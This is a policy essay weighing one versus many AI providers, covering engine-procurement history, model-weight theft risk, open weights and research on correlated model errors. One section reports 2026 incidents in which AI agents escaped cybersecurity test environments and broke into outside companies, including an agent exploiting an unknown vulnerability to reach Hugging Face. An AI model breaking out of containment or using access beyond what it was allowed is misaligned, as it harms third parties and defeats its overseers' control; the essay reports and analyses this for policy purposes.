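Governments have paid for second suppliers before. In the 1970s the US Air Force depended on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the F100 engine that powered its F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. Bolkcom (2009), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, a report for Congress, recounts that Pratt & Whitney was reluctant to fix the faults fully without more money. After hearings in 1979, Congress funded work on a rival engine from General Electric, the F110. From 1984 to 1994 the two companies competed every year for the Air Force's orders, in what became known as the Great Engine War.

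The government spent over $376 million to develop General Electric's engine and another $600 million to make Pratt & Whitney's more competitive. Splitting the first order also cost more than giving all of it to either company, according to the *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Air Force accepted the higher price because it expected later savings and more responsive suppliers.

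The competition does seem to have made the suppliers more responsive. General Electric won 75% of the engines in the first year. Over the next few years both companies cut prices and treated their customer better, and by 1990 Pratt & Whitney had won back 64%, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025). According to a chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*, the first engines in the competition had 5–15% more thrust than the old F100 and were twice as reliable and twice as easy to maintain.

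It is much less clear whether the Air Force saved money. It had predicted savings of $3 billion over 20 years, but according to the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* article, it is hard to establish whether it achieved them. Bolkcom cites an estimate by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, that competition saved between 11% and 18% before set-up costs. Pratt & Whitney, which had lost half its business, maintained that there was no evidence of savings.

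Congress later tried the same thing with the F-35 fighter. By 2009 it had provided about $2.5 billion for a second engine, while the Pentagon had tried three years in a row to cancel the engine. In 2007, three official studies used the same data to estimate how much competition would have to save to cover the second engine's cost.

| Study | Saving needed to break even | Break-even date |
|---|---|---|
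| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 10.3–12.3% | Late 2020s |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 18% | About 2040 |
| Pentagon cost analysts | 25.6% | About 2040 |

Past competitions had saved up to 20%, so the second engine looked worthwhile on GAO's figures but likely to lose money on the Pentagon's. The figures differed partly because GAO expected competing companies to pay for later engine improvements themselves. The two higher figures were also based on the companies competing for maintenance work, although the Pentagon had rarely combined maintenance and purchases in one competition. All three studies found that a second engine would bring benefits besides money. For example, a fault in one type would ground only part of the fleet. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2011.

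These cases are most useful for judging whether a government should buy AI from two suppliers. The Air Force was one large customer that could shift orders between companies every year, and households can't bargain like that. A ministry today would also start more easily than the Air Force did, because several labs already make capable models and it would not have to pay to develop a rival.

A government that did have to create a rival AI provider would probably find it harder than the Air Force found creating a rival engine supplier. The Air Force's programme cost just under $1 billion, about a tenth of the value of the engines that Pratt & Whitney had delivered by early 1984. If Vipra and Korinek are right that fixed costs dominate in AI, a second frontier model would cost proportionally much more. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*,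 also attribute the engines' success partly to low technical risk, because both companies made small changes to existing designs. Developing a new frontier model is riskier than modifying an existing engine.

Another engine competition, for the F/A-18 fighter, suggests that such a rule should require different designs as well as different companies. Both companies built the same General Electric design, so they could compete only on cost. Analysts cited by Bolkcom say that this did not match the results of the contest between two different engines. A ministry that bought two assistants built on one model would probably be disappointed in the same way.

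### Innovation and shared costs

Supporters of dispersal can fairly reply to the charge of duplication that rival labs don't simply repeat each other's work. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to commercialise models based on it. ChatGPT's release then seems to have pushed other companies to launch their own products. If Google had been the only AI company, the public might have waited much longer for a chatbot.

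Even a small speed-up could cover the cost in the example. Suppose each year brings an improvement worth $100 a year to every user, and competition makes it available three months sooner. Each user would then gain $25 a year, more than the $15 that the three extra providers cost. These figures are invented, and the benefit probably shrinks as providers are added, since a sixth lab using the same methods as the other five is less likely to find something new.

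Competition can also slow research down. After ChatGPT came out, Google began to hold back its AI papers until it had turned the work into products. Other labs then had to rediscover results that Google would previously have published.

The innovation reply is also weaker for providers that a rule keeps in business, because a company with a guaranteed contract has less reason to improve. The Air Force dealt with this by letting each company's share of the orders rise or fall from year to year. A ministry could do the same by always keeping two AI suppliers but giving more work to whichever had served it better.

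Public funding, the usual answer to the cost of small providers, moves that cost from users to taxpayers without reducing it. To lower the total, providers have to share some of the work. If the four in the example shared $2 billion of data and research and each spent another $3 billion separately, the total would be $14 billion, or $14 per user instead of $20.

Sharing a data centre does not remove the cost of training several models. Four companies that train four models in a public data centre still need enough chips for four training runs. They might leave fewer machines idle, and small companies would get hardware they could not afford alone, but whoever ran the data centre could shut down all four companies' work.

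Sharing a trained model would save far more, since Vipra and Korinek report that adapting a model costs much less than training it. If the four providers shared a model that cost $4.5 billion a year and each spent $500 million adapting it, the total would be $6.5 billion. That is only $1.50 more per user than a single provider would cost, but all four assistants would share that model's faults.

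## The security case against many providers

Four assistants built on one model share its faults, but a thief trying to steal it has only one developer to break into. If four developers each built a frontier model for their own assistant, the thief could try all four and would need to succeed only once. Critics of dispersal who worry mainly about theft, accidents and misuse start from this argument.

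### Reach and single failures

Some harms grow with a provider's reach. If an assistant with a tenth of the users gives a slanted account of a border dispute, the other nine-tenths don't see it.

Other harms need only one failure at any provider. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. As ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains, someone who steals them can get many of the model's capabilities without paying to develop it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards. The damage depends on what the model can do and hardly at all on how many customers its developer had.

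An invented example shows how dispersal affects each kind of harm. Suppose every provider has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, independently of the others. With ten providers, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If each has a tenth of the users, the expected share of users affected is 10 × 2% × 10% = 2%, the same as with a single provider.

| | One provider | Ten equal providers |
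|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 2% | 18.3% |
| Expected share of users affected | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that more than half of users are affected | 2% | Less than one in ten million |

Dispersal makes a failure that reaches most of the public extremely unlikely, though it doesn't lower the average share of users affected. Limiting the reach of a single failure is a real gain for public opinion, because by Prat's index a provider with a tenth of the public's attention could overturn a lead of at most 11 points. For stolen weights, the ninefold rise in the chance of at least one failure matters more than the limited reach.

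The security objection applies only to providers that hold something dangerous, such as model weights. Ten assistants can rent the same model without creating new copies of its weights, and moving users from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't create any either. The objection is therefore weak against opening WhatsApp to rival assistants or banning exclusive contracts, but much stronger against paying for five more frontier developers.

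### How well do the labs protect their models?

The 2% figure may be too low for theft by a capable state. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at this level can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* had earlier given a similar estimate, levels two to three for most labs, and said that reaching level five, the level needed against the most capable states, could take five years of research and heavy investment.

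Insiders are also a threat. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the newspaper's sources says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

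If those employees are right, competition can raise each company's risk as well as the number of companies at risk. The ten providers in the example might then each have a 3% chance of failure, which would put the chance of at least one failure at 26%. But if a hostile state could already break into any lab it chose, having one lab would be no safer than having ten.

### One well-defended project or several?

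Merging the developers would leave fewer targets. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single Western AGI project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would probably also get the government's best protection. They think its weights would be harder to steal, other things being equal.

They doubt that other things would be equal. A national project might convince China that AGI was worth stealing at almost any cost, so attacks could come earlier and with more resources. The project might also grow very large. In their example, if three labs of 100 people each became one project of 1,000, a foreign intelligence service would have over three times as many people to try to recruit. They conclude that they can't tell whether merging would make theft less likely. They are more confident that it would protect the weights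 from weaker thieves than from China.

A critic commenting on Forethought's note objected that this argument compares the two arrangements at the same date, when a merged project might have a more capable model, which would be more tempting to steal. But the danger depends on what the model can do, not on the year. If both arrangements had equally capable models, those models would be equally tempting to steal, and the merged project would guard its model better, so merging should reduce theft. Merging might also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but the critic would count that as a separate problem.

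Davidson and Hadshar argued that the decision to merge would itself provoke China, which would try harder to steal from an American national project than from private companies with equally good models. The critic accepted that this was plausible but said it described China's motivation, not an incentive, and the note's wording was changed. Comparing the two at equal capability still seems the better method, but nobody has good evidence on how much harder China would try merely because the United States had centralised.

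Another critic illustrates the risk with hypothetical odds. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the hacker must divide the effort, so the chance at each falls to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Three projects would be safer than one only if the chance at each fell below about 21%. The critic also expects companies to differ in how much they spend on security, which would leave the weakest especially exposed.

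The reply was that each project only needs to be secure enough, whether or not a single project would be more secure. On this view, the US government could probably bring two to five projects up to level four on RAND's security scale, and perhaps level five. That may be feasible, but the *Financial Times* report suggests it hadn't happened by December 2026.

Merging the labs would not by itself close the gaps in their security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a competent adversary could use the labs' current weaknesses to compromise a national project too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for AGI development under direct US government control.

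Other disasters, like theft, might need only one failure. The critic who used invented odds compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are AIs that would turn against people. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. Hadshar and Davidson's side answers that a dangerous AI would do less damage if powerful safe AIs also existed. More projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and everyone else could learn from one success.

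The two sides mainly disagree about whether attacking is easier than defending. If one hostile AI could do damage that several friendly ones couldn't prevent, each additional developer would increase the danger. If the friendly ones could contain it, having several developers would protect against one of them building a hostile AI. Even the defender of multiple projects later wrote in the discussion that two were probably better than either one or six. Someone who holds that view has little reason to support creating many more frontier developers.

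### The 2026 incidents: four developers and one contractor

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can hack, normally inside an isolated, simulated network.

Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI detected the activity only after it had been contained. Anthropic reported breaches at three organisations, and Meta reported one. Google was the last to report, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

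If four developers each had an independent 2% chance of a certain kind of failure in a given year, the odds of all four having it that year would be about one in six million. So when four developers do have similar failures in one year, either the true risk was far higher than 2% or the failures had a common cause. Four such failures don't prove that more developers mean more accidents.

Most of the breaches had a common cause. All four companies used Irregular, a testing firm with 50 employees, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Irregular said its test environments had "unintentionally" given some models internet access. It later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies in its tests came from the same issue. Constantin argues that four labs losing control of their models would be evidence about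 the models' capabilities, whereas one misconfigured test environment is evidence about how companies manage a supplier.

This explanation doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that the agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet from there. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating this escape and the contractor's mistake as one story. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes another incident that did not involve Irregular, which occurred during a different firm's test of the Chinese model Kimi.

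The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the security case. One developer's failure harmed an outside company, and it would have done the same harm if hardly anyone had used ChatGPT. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside frontier AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them." Each additional developer that tests dangerous capabilities is another place where such a failure can happen.

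The Irregular cases are much weaker evidence, because a single developer using the same faulty environment could have had the same accident. They do show that separate developers can share a point of failure that counting providers would not reveal. Sharing a contractor had the advantage that a single repair fixed the environment for all its clients, but it also meant that one small firm knew about the problem at several leading labs before the public did. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in early August to say whether any other clients were affected. Google's disclosure came about six weeks later.

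### Who would inspect ten frontier labs?

Each additional frontier developer also needs inspectors, and few people can do the work. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find its three breaches, or about one in every 47,000. An inspector who checked a small sample would very likely have missed them all.

Public inspectors have had security problems too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in one of AISI's cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

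Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. That would make inspection more thorough but also more demanding. A country with 100 qualified inspectors could assign 20 to each of five labs, but only ten to each of ten labs. Training more inspectors takes time, so a government that wanted more frontier developers would have to start training them well before those developers arrived.

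Labs should also avoid all relying on the same tester. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes how much the top labs had trusted the testing firm Irregular. A second firm with its own test environment would cost more, but a mistake in one environment would be less likely to affect every developer.

### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights. Publishing weights disperses control further than any other policy could, because once people have downloaded a model, no company can cut off their access or change their copy's answers.

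For the same reason, the developer can't correct a dangerous mistake. If a company discovers that criminals are using its hosted model to write malicious code, it can retrain the model, block the criminals' accounts or withdraw the service. It can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers, and whoever runs them can remove the safeguards.

How dangerous this is depends on what the models can do. In late 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare for a new capability before anyone can run it unsupervised. A critic in the Forethought discussion guessed that if the leading projects held back, open-source developers and others might catch up in one to three years. But the lag only delays the problem, and anyone who steals a frontier model avoids it. If an open model is a year behind, it will be able to do next year what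 worries security officials about frontier models today.

American policy currently treats open models more lightly than closed ones. Pardesi and Dey report that the Trump administration told developers it would exempt open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, from its planned voluntary safety tests. This makes some sense while open models are well behind, but not if they catch up. Opinion is divided, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an August newsletter issue, covered an open letter on the importance of open-weight models and another that called for controls on the pace of AI development.

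A supporter of dispersal doesn't have to defend every open release. A new open model adds little danger if it is no more capable than those already available, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already download one. It may still add variety if its developer trained it on different languages and sources. Public money for European open models, which Küsters recommends, would be fairly safe if those models were no more capable than existing open ones. The case for publishing the weights of the most capable model in the world is much weaker.

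The compulsory sale of model weights, which Hadshar and Davidson suggest, would also weaken security because every buyer would hold another copy that someone could steal.

### Google's objection to opening Android

Before the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android functions to rival assistants, Google said the measures could "compromise user privacy, security, and innovation," according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* (2026).

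A malicious assistant on Android would mostly harm the people who installed it, so the damage would grow with its number of users. Ordinary precautions, such as the certificate and Google's power to suspend harmful assistants, should stop many bad ones before they become popular.

Google's objection is stronger when applied to the new connections between assistants and the phone. A flaw in one of them could be present on every phone running that version of Android, and an attacker might be able to exploit it through an ordinary app. But Gemini already reads screens and acts inside other apps, so phones carry some of this risk whether or not rivals get access. The risk is a reason for independent experts to examine the connections before August 2027, when most of them must be ready, but it doesn't justify reserving them for Gemini.

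### Common standards and different designs

Those who want several frontier developers can answer the theft argument by calling for better security at all of them. Forethought's note suggests that the US government could set very high security standards and leave companies to meet them, since the profits at stake would give them ample reason to comply. It concedes that such standards might be hard to audit. The government could also protect the labs itself, or fund research to make strong security cheaper.

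A common standard would ease the conflict between speed and safety that former OpenAI employees describe. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security," The Indian Express reports. If every American lab had to take the same precautions, none would fall behind the others by taking them, though they might still lose ground to foreign labs not bound by the standard.

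The standard would have to become stricter as the number of developers grew. In the earlier example, to keep the chance of any failure at 2% a year, each of five developers would have to limit its own risk to about 0.4%, and each of ten to 0.2%. Strong security is expensive even for a lab with few customers, so a strict enough standard could drive smaller developers out of the market. Applying it only to models above a certain capability would exempt companies whose models are not worth stealing.

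Another reply is that different designs protect against a shared flaw. This protection works well when people need at least one provider to keep running, as with a hospital's second AI supplier or the F-35's second engine.

Diversity among providers makes services more reliable, but it can also make it easier to steal a frontier model from at least one of them. If ten providers each had a 2% chance of a security failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 18.3%. If all ten used identical security, that chance would be only 2%, although a thief who broke it could take all ten models. If the models were about equally capable, the other nine would be worth little to someone who already had one.

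### One trainer, many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson's sharing plan, in which one project trains the models and several companies sell them, tries to avoid this conflict. A stricter version discussed under Forethought's note would limit the project by law to pre-training (the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), tests for catastrophic risks, and any further training those jobs required. More than five private companies would compete to sell the resulting models and would test them for particular uses.

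Because the trainer couldn't sell to the public, it couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Western developers would not race each other to train larger models, though they might still race China. According to the proposal, someone would still have to work out whether the limits on the trainer's power would hold.

Security depends largely on where the weights are kept. If the sellers adapted the model through a controlled connection to the trainer's computers, the weights could stay in one well-guarded place. But if each seller received a copy, a thief would have as many targets as before, and the trainer's standards would protect the weights only if every seller met them too.

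The design also produces less pluralism than one might expect from the number of sellers, because a slant or hidden fault from pre-training would reach all of them at once. Having several trainers would reduce that danger but create more targets.

A commenter in the same discussion prefers a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which one coalition would develop several AGIs together. Its members could train them at the same time on separate groups of computers. They would have more than one set of weights to protect, but they could agree on common defences, and no single trainer would control every model.

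## Whether separate providers influence people independently

Training several models, whether inside one coalition or in competing companies, adds variety only if the models give different answers. If ten separately owned assistants all give the same account of a pension reform, the public still hears roughly one account. This matters most to the pluralist case, because other benefits of having several providers don't require the models to differ. A hospital cut off by OpenAI could switch to Anthropic even if the two models answered every question identically, and identical products can still compete on price.

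### Counting independent voices

A standard formula from statistics discounts a group's size for how alike its members are. Suppose each of *N* providers has some accidental slant on an issue, which varies around a fair answer with variance σ². Let *r* be the average correlation between two providers' slants, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. If people use the providers in equal numbers, the average slant that the public hears has variance

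σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

With *M* completely independent providers, it would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of independent voices:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

| Providers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.56 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.33 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of *r* = 0.6, ten providers are equivalent to about 1.56 independent ones, and adding more providers cannot raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

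The formula covers only unintended slant. When xAI told Grok to distrust the media, ChatGPT and Claude did not change, and they wouldn't have even if all three models had been near copies beforehand. Separate owners therefore still protect the public against manipulation by one owner. Similarity may even help here, because an assistant that suddenly departs from nine others that agree is easy to spot. But a high *r* makes it less likely that ten providers will correct each other's accidental slants.

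### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest studies of resemblance use questions with known answers, where researchers can separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

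HELM's 60% agreement rate is not a correlation, and some of the agreement is due to chance, so it can't go straight into the formula as *r* = 0.6. Correcting for the 33% expected by chance leaves (60 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 40%, on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. If these are treated loosely as correlations, ten providers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent providers on HELM and 2.5 on Hugging Face.

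Kim and colleagues also ran a test that yields an actual correlation. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand. Models of average accuracy from different companies tended to overrate and underrate the same applicants, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors. At that level, ten providers would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation is probably too high, though, because an odd judgement by the human rater counts as an error by every model at once.

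Common ownership explained little of the agreement between models' errors, so a policy that counts owners would miss most of it. On HELM, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. By the study's regression, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

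Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a more careful measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

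where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. CAPA also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option, so a model split 51–49 counts as close to one split 49–51. On this measure, the mistakes of popular frontier models became more alike as the models became more capable.

Shared mistakes make second opinions less useful. Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and these judges favoured models similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). A person who checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini has a similar problem, because Gemini will confirm any mistake the two share.

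Researchers use the term monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, for a state in which many decisions come from the same or closely similar models. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested how close the market is to a monoculture, using 50 models, six prediction tasks and four versions of each prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all shut out the same person, and rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions.

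### Questions without a right answer

Much of public debate concerns questions with no single correct answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured agreement among models on prompts with hundreds of equally good answers, such as "Name a tree." Parikh gave 96 of these prompts to 105 models, eight times each, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

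People's answers are much more varied than the models'. In older surveys of American students, 31% named oak first when asked for a tree. Parikh gave each model one vote and compared the models with the students on 14 categories. The models' answers were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 options, and the students' as if split evenly among 8.9. The main exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States and the models' answers were spread across Japan, France and Canada. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the second most common one. When the census asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

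One-word answers either match or don't, so comparing them avoids a dispute about earlier evidence. As Parikh recounts, Jiang and colleagues used software to score how close two texts were in meaning, and found strong similarity across models' answers to 26,000 open-ended queries. Critics then showed that 20–32% of pairs of genuinely different answers scored above the threshold for similarity, though some of the effect remained.

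A model that always answers "oak" to a question about trees might still explain both sides of a tax dispute well. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) offers an example closer to opinion. It describes models that write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception, so the output is narrower than the text the models learned from. If several assistants did this with government policies, each could look reasonable on its own even though all of them left out the criticism.

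Advice from different providers can also converge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies each day for 30 days. On the first day, agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini all chose the same company most often, and it drew up to 76% of requests. Splitting the agents among the three vendors had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. The most popular company changed with the set of companies on offer, so the models may simply have agreed about which was the best deal. Counting how often models agree cannot distinguish this harmless kind of agreement from shared bias.

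### The choice of baseline

All these findings compare the models with some idea of how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the answer depends heavily on that idea. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the correlated-errors study, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.)

Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and that two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Each scores 60% overall. A baseline calculated only from these overall scores predicts that the models will be both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. They will actually match on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, which averages 70%. The extra 18 points could be mistaken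 for monoculture, but they come entirely from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a model from educational testing. It gives each question *i* a difficulty *d* and a discrimination *a* (how sharply the question separates strong from weak models), and each AI model *j* an ability θ. The chance of a correct response is then

σ(*aᵢ*θ*ⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

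where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. (With this sign, a higher *d* means an easier question.) Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated, which is hard to believe. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any agreement, and they say they cannot tell which reading of the HELM results is right.

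For public opinion, why models agree may matter less than Jo and colleagues' argument suggests. If ten assistants give the same wrong account of a war because the question is hard, the public still hears it from all ten. A fair test would compare the assistants with what people would otherwise hear, such as ten newspapers, which would also share some mistakes about a difficult subject. Parikh's comparison with students is a crude version of this test, and the models were clearly less varied than the students. But the reason for the agreement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because a rule that separates the providers will not prevent shared mistakes that come from the difficulty of the question.

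### Where the similarity comes from

Most developers start by training their models on much the same public text, which seems to explain much of the similarity. Parikh examined open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Before they were trained to answer questions, these models already ranked the most popular answer first among the usual candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

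The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, strengthens that preference by training the model on examples of good answers. For one version of the open model OLMo, this raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%, and later stages added little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer at all. But developers who imitate each other's idea of a helpful reply will probably push their models towards the same answers.

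Models also learn from other models. Parikh notes that DeepSeek trained one version of its chat model on the output of another DeepSeek model, and a growing share of the web is AI-written text that any developer may collect. The word "serendipity" shows how a habit might spread this way. OLMo never chose it before fine-tuning and chose it 14% of the time afterwards. An artificial "random word" tool in the fine-tuning data returned it more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, but coincidence seems unlikely.

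Shared suppliers can produce the same effect without imitation. Many employers screen applicants with algorithms from the same few vendors (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). Someone who applies to ten companies may therefore be screened by far fewer than ten algorithms.

Assistants that look things up can also share news sources. If every assistant takes 40% of its news citations from one newspaper, 20% from a second and 10% from each of four others, the HHI of cited news is 1,600 + 400 + 4 × 100 = 2,400, whether the public uses one assistant or twenty. If the most-cited newspaper gets a story wrong, 40% of every assistant's news citations come from a paper that got it wrong. More assistants would help only if they cited different outlets, which is less likely if they share a search index or Google's click data.

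Some similarity comes from accuracy, which is a more welcome cause. Questions usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so accurate models agree more often. Other similarity remains unexplained. For example, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

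### Why a better shared algorithm can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that agreement can do harm even when everyone agrees because they have chosen the best model. They modeled two firms that hire one person each, in a random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own private method or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

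In a simplified version with invented numbers, one applicant is far better than the rest. A private method ranks her first 75% of the time, and the shared algorithm 90% of the time. When either method doesn't rank her first, it ranks her too low to be hired.

| What the two firms use | Chance that either firm hires her | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the shared algorithm | 90% | 45% |
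| Both use private methods | 93.75% | 46.9% |
| One of each | 97.5% | Shared 56.25%, private 41.25% |

If both firms use private methods, she goes unhired only when both miss her, which happens 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. But each firm gains by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. Its chance of hiring her rises from 46.9% to 56.25% if the other stays private, and from 41.25% to 45% if the other has switched. So both switch, and each ends up with a 45% chance, slightly lower than the 46.9% it had when both used private methods.

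Something similar could happen with assistants. Each newsroom might sensibly check its facts with the most accurate model available. If they all used the same model, the country would have one chance instead of several to catch that model's mistakes.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

Manish Raghavan has since come to defend monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go through the main objections, mostly as they apply to hiring, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Their arguments about hiring are good, but several depend on features of a job market that public opinion lacks.

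The most common objection to every firm using the same algorithm is that an applicant it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs doesn't change. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without under any system. Using different algorithms can exclude people too, since an applicant whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different first choice.

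Kim and colleagues' simulations fit this reply. In one, each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Independent choices would have left about 0.3% of applicants without an interview (0.75²⁰), but firms using a random mix of AI models left out about 20%. When each firm had only one job and each applicant could accept only one offer, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

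Unlike hiring, public debate has no fixed number of places to fill, so if ten assistants all leave out a small party's argument about housing, none of them has to include it. Hedden and Raghavan accept this kind of limit. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, though they expect juries to seek some difference so that people keep watching. AI providers could have the same incentive, but the census suggests that it hasn't made their assistants' answers very different so far. In the freight market, the favourite haulier filled up and raised its prices, which sent customers elsewhere, but an opinion doesn't become more expensive when everyone holds it. The exclusion objection is therefore much stronger for public opinion than for hiring.

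A single algorithm might reduce people's agency by leaving them unable to improve their chances, or increase it by giving them just one system to game. Hedden and Raghavan think agency counts both for and against using a single algorithm. For instance, a variety of algorithms rewards people who can apply more often, and they tend to be richer. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

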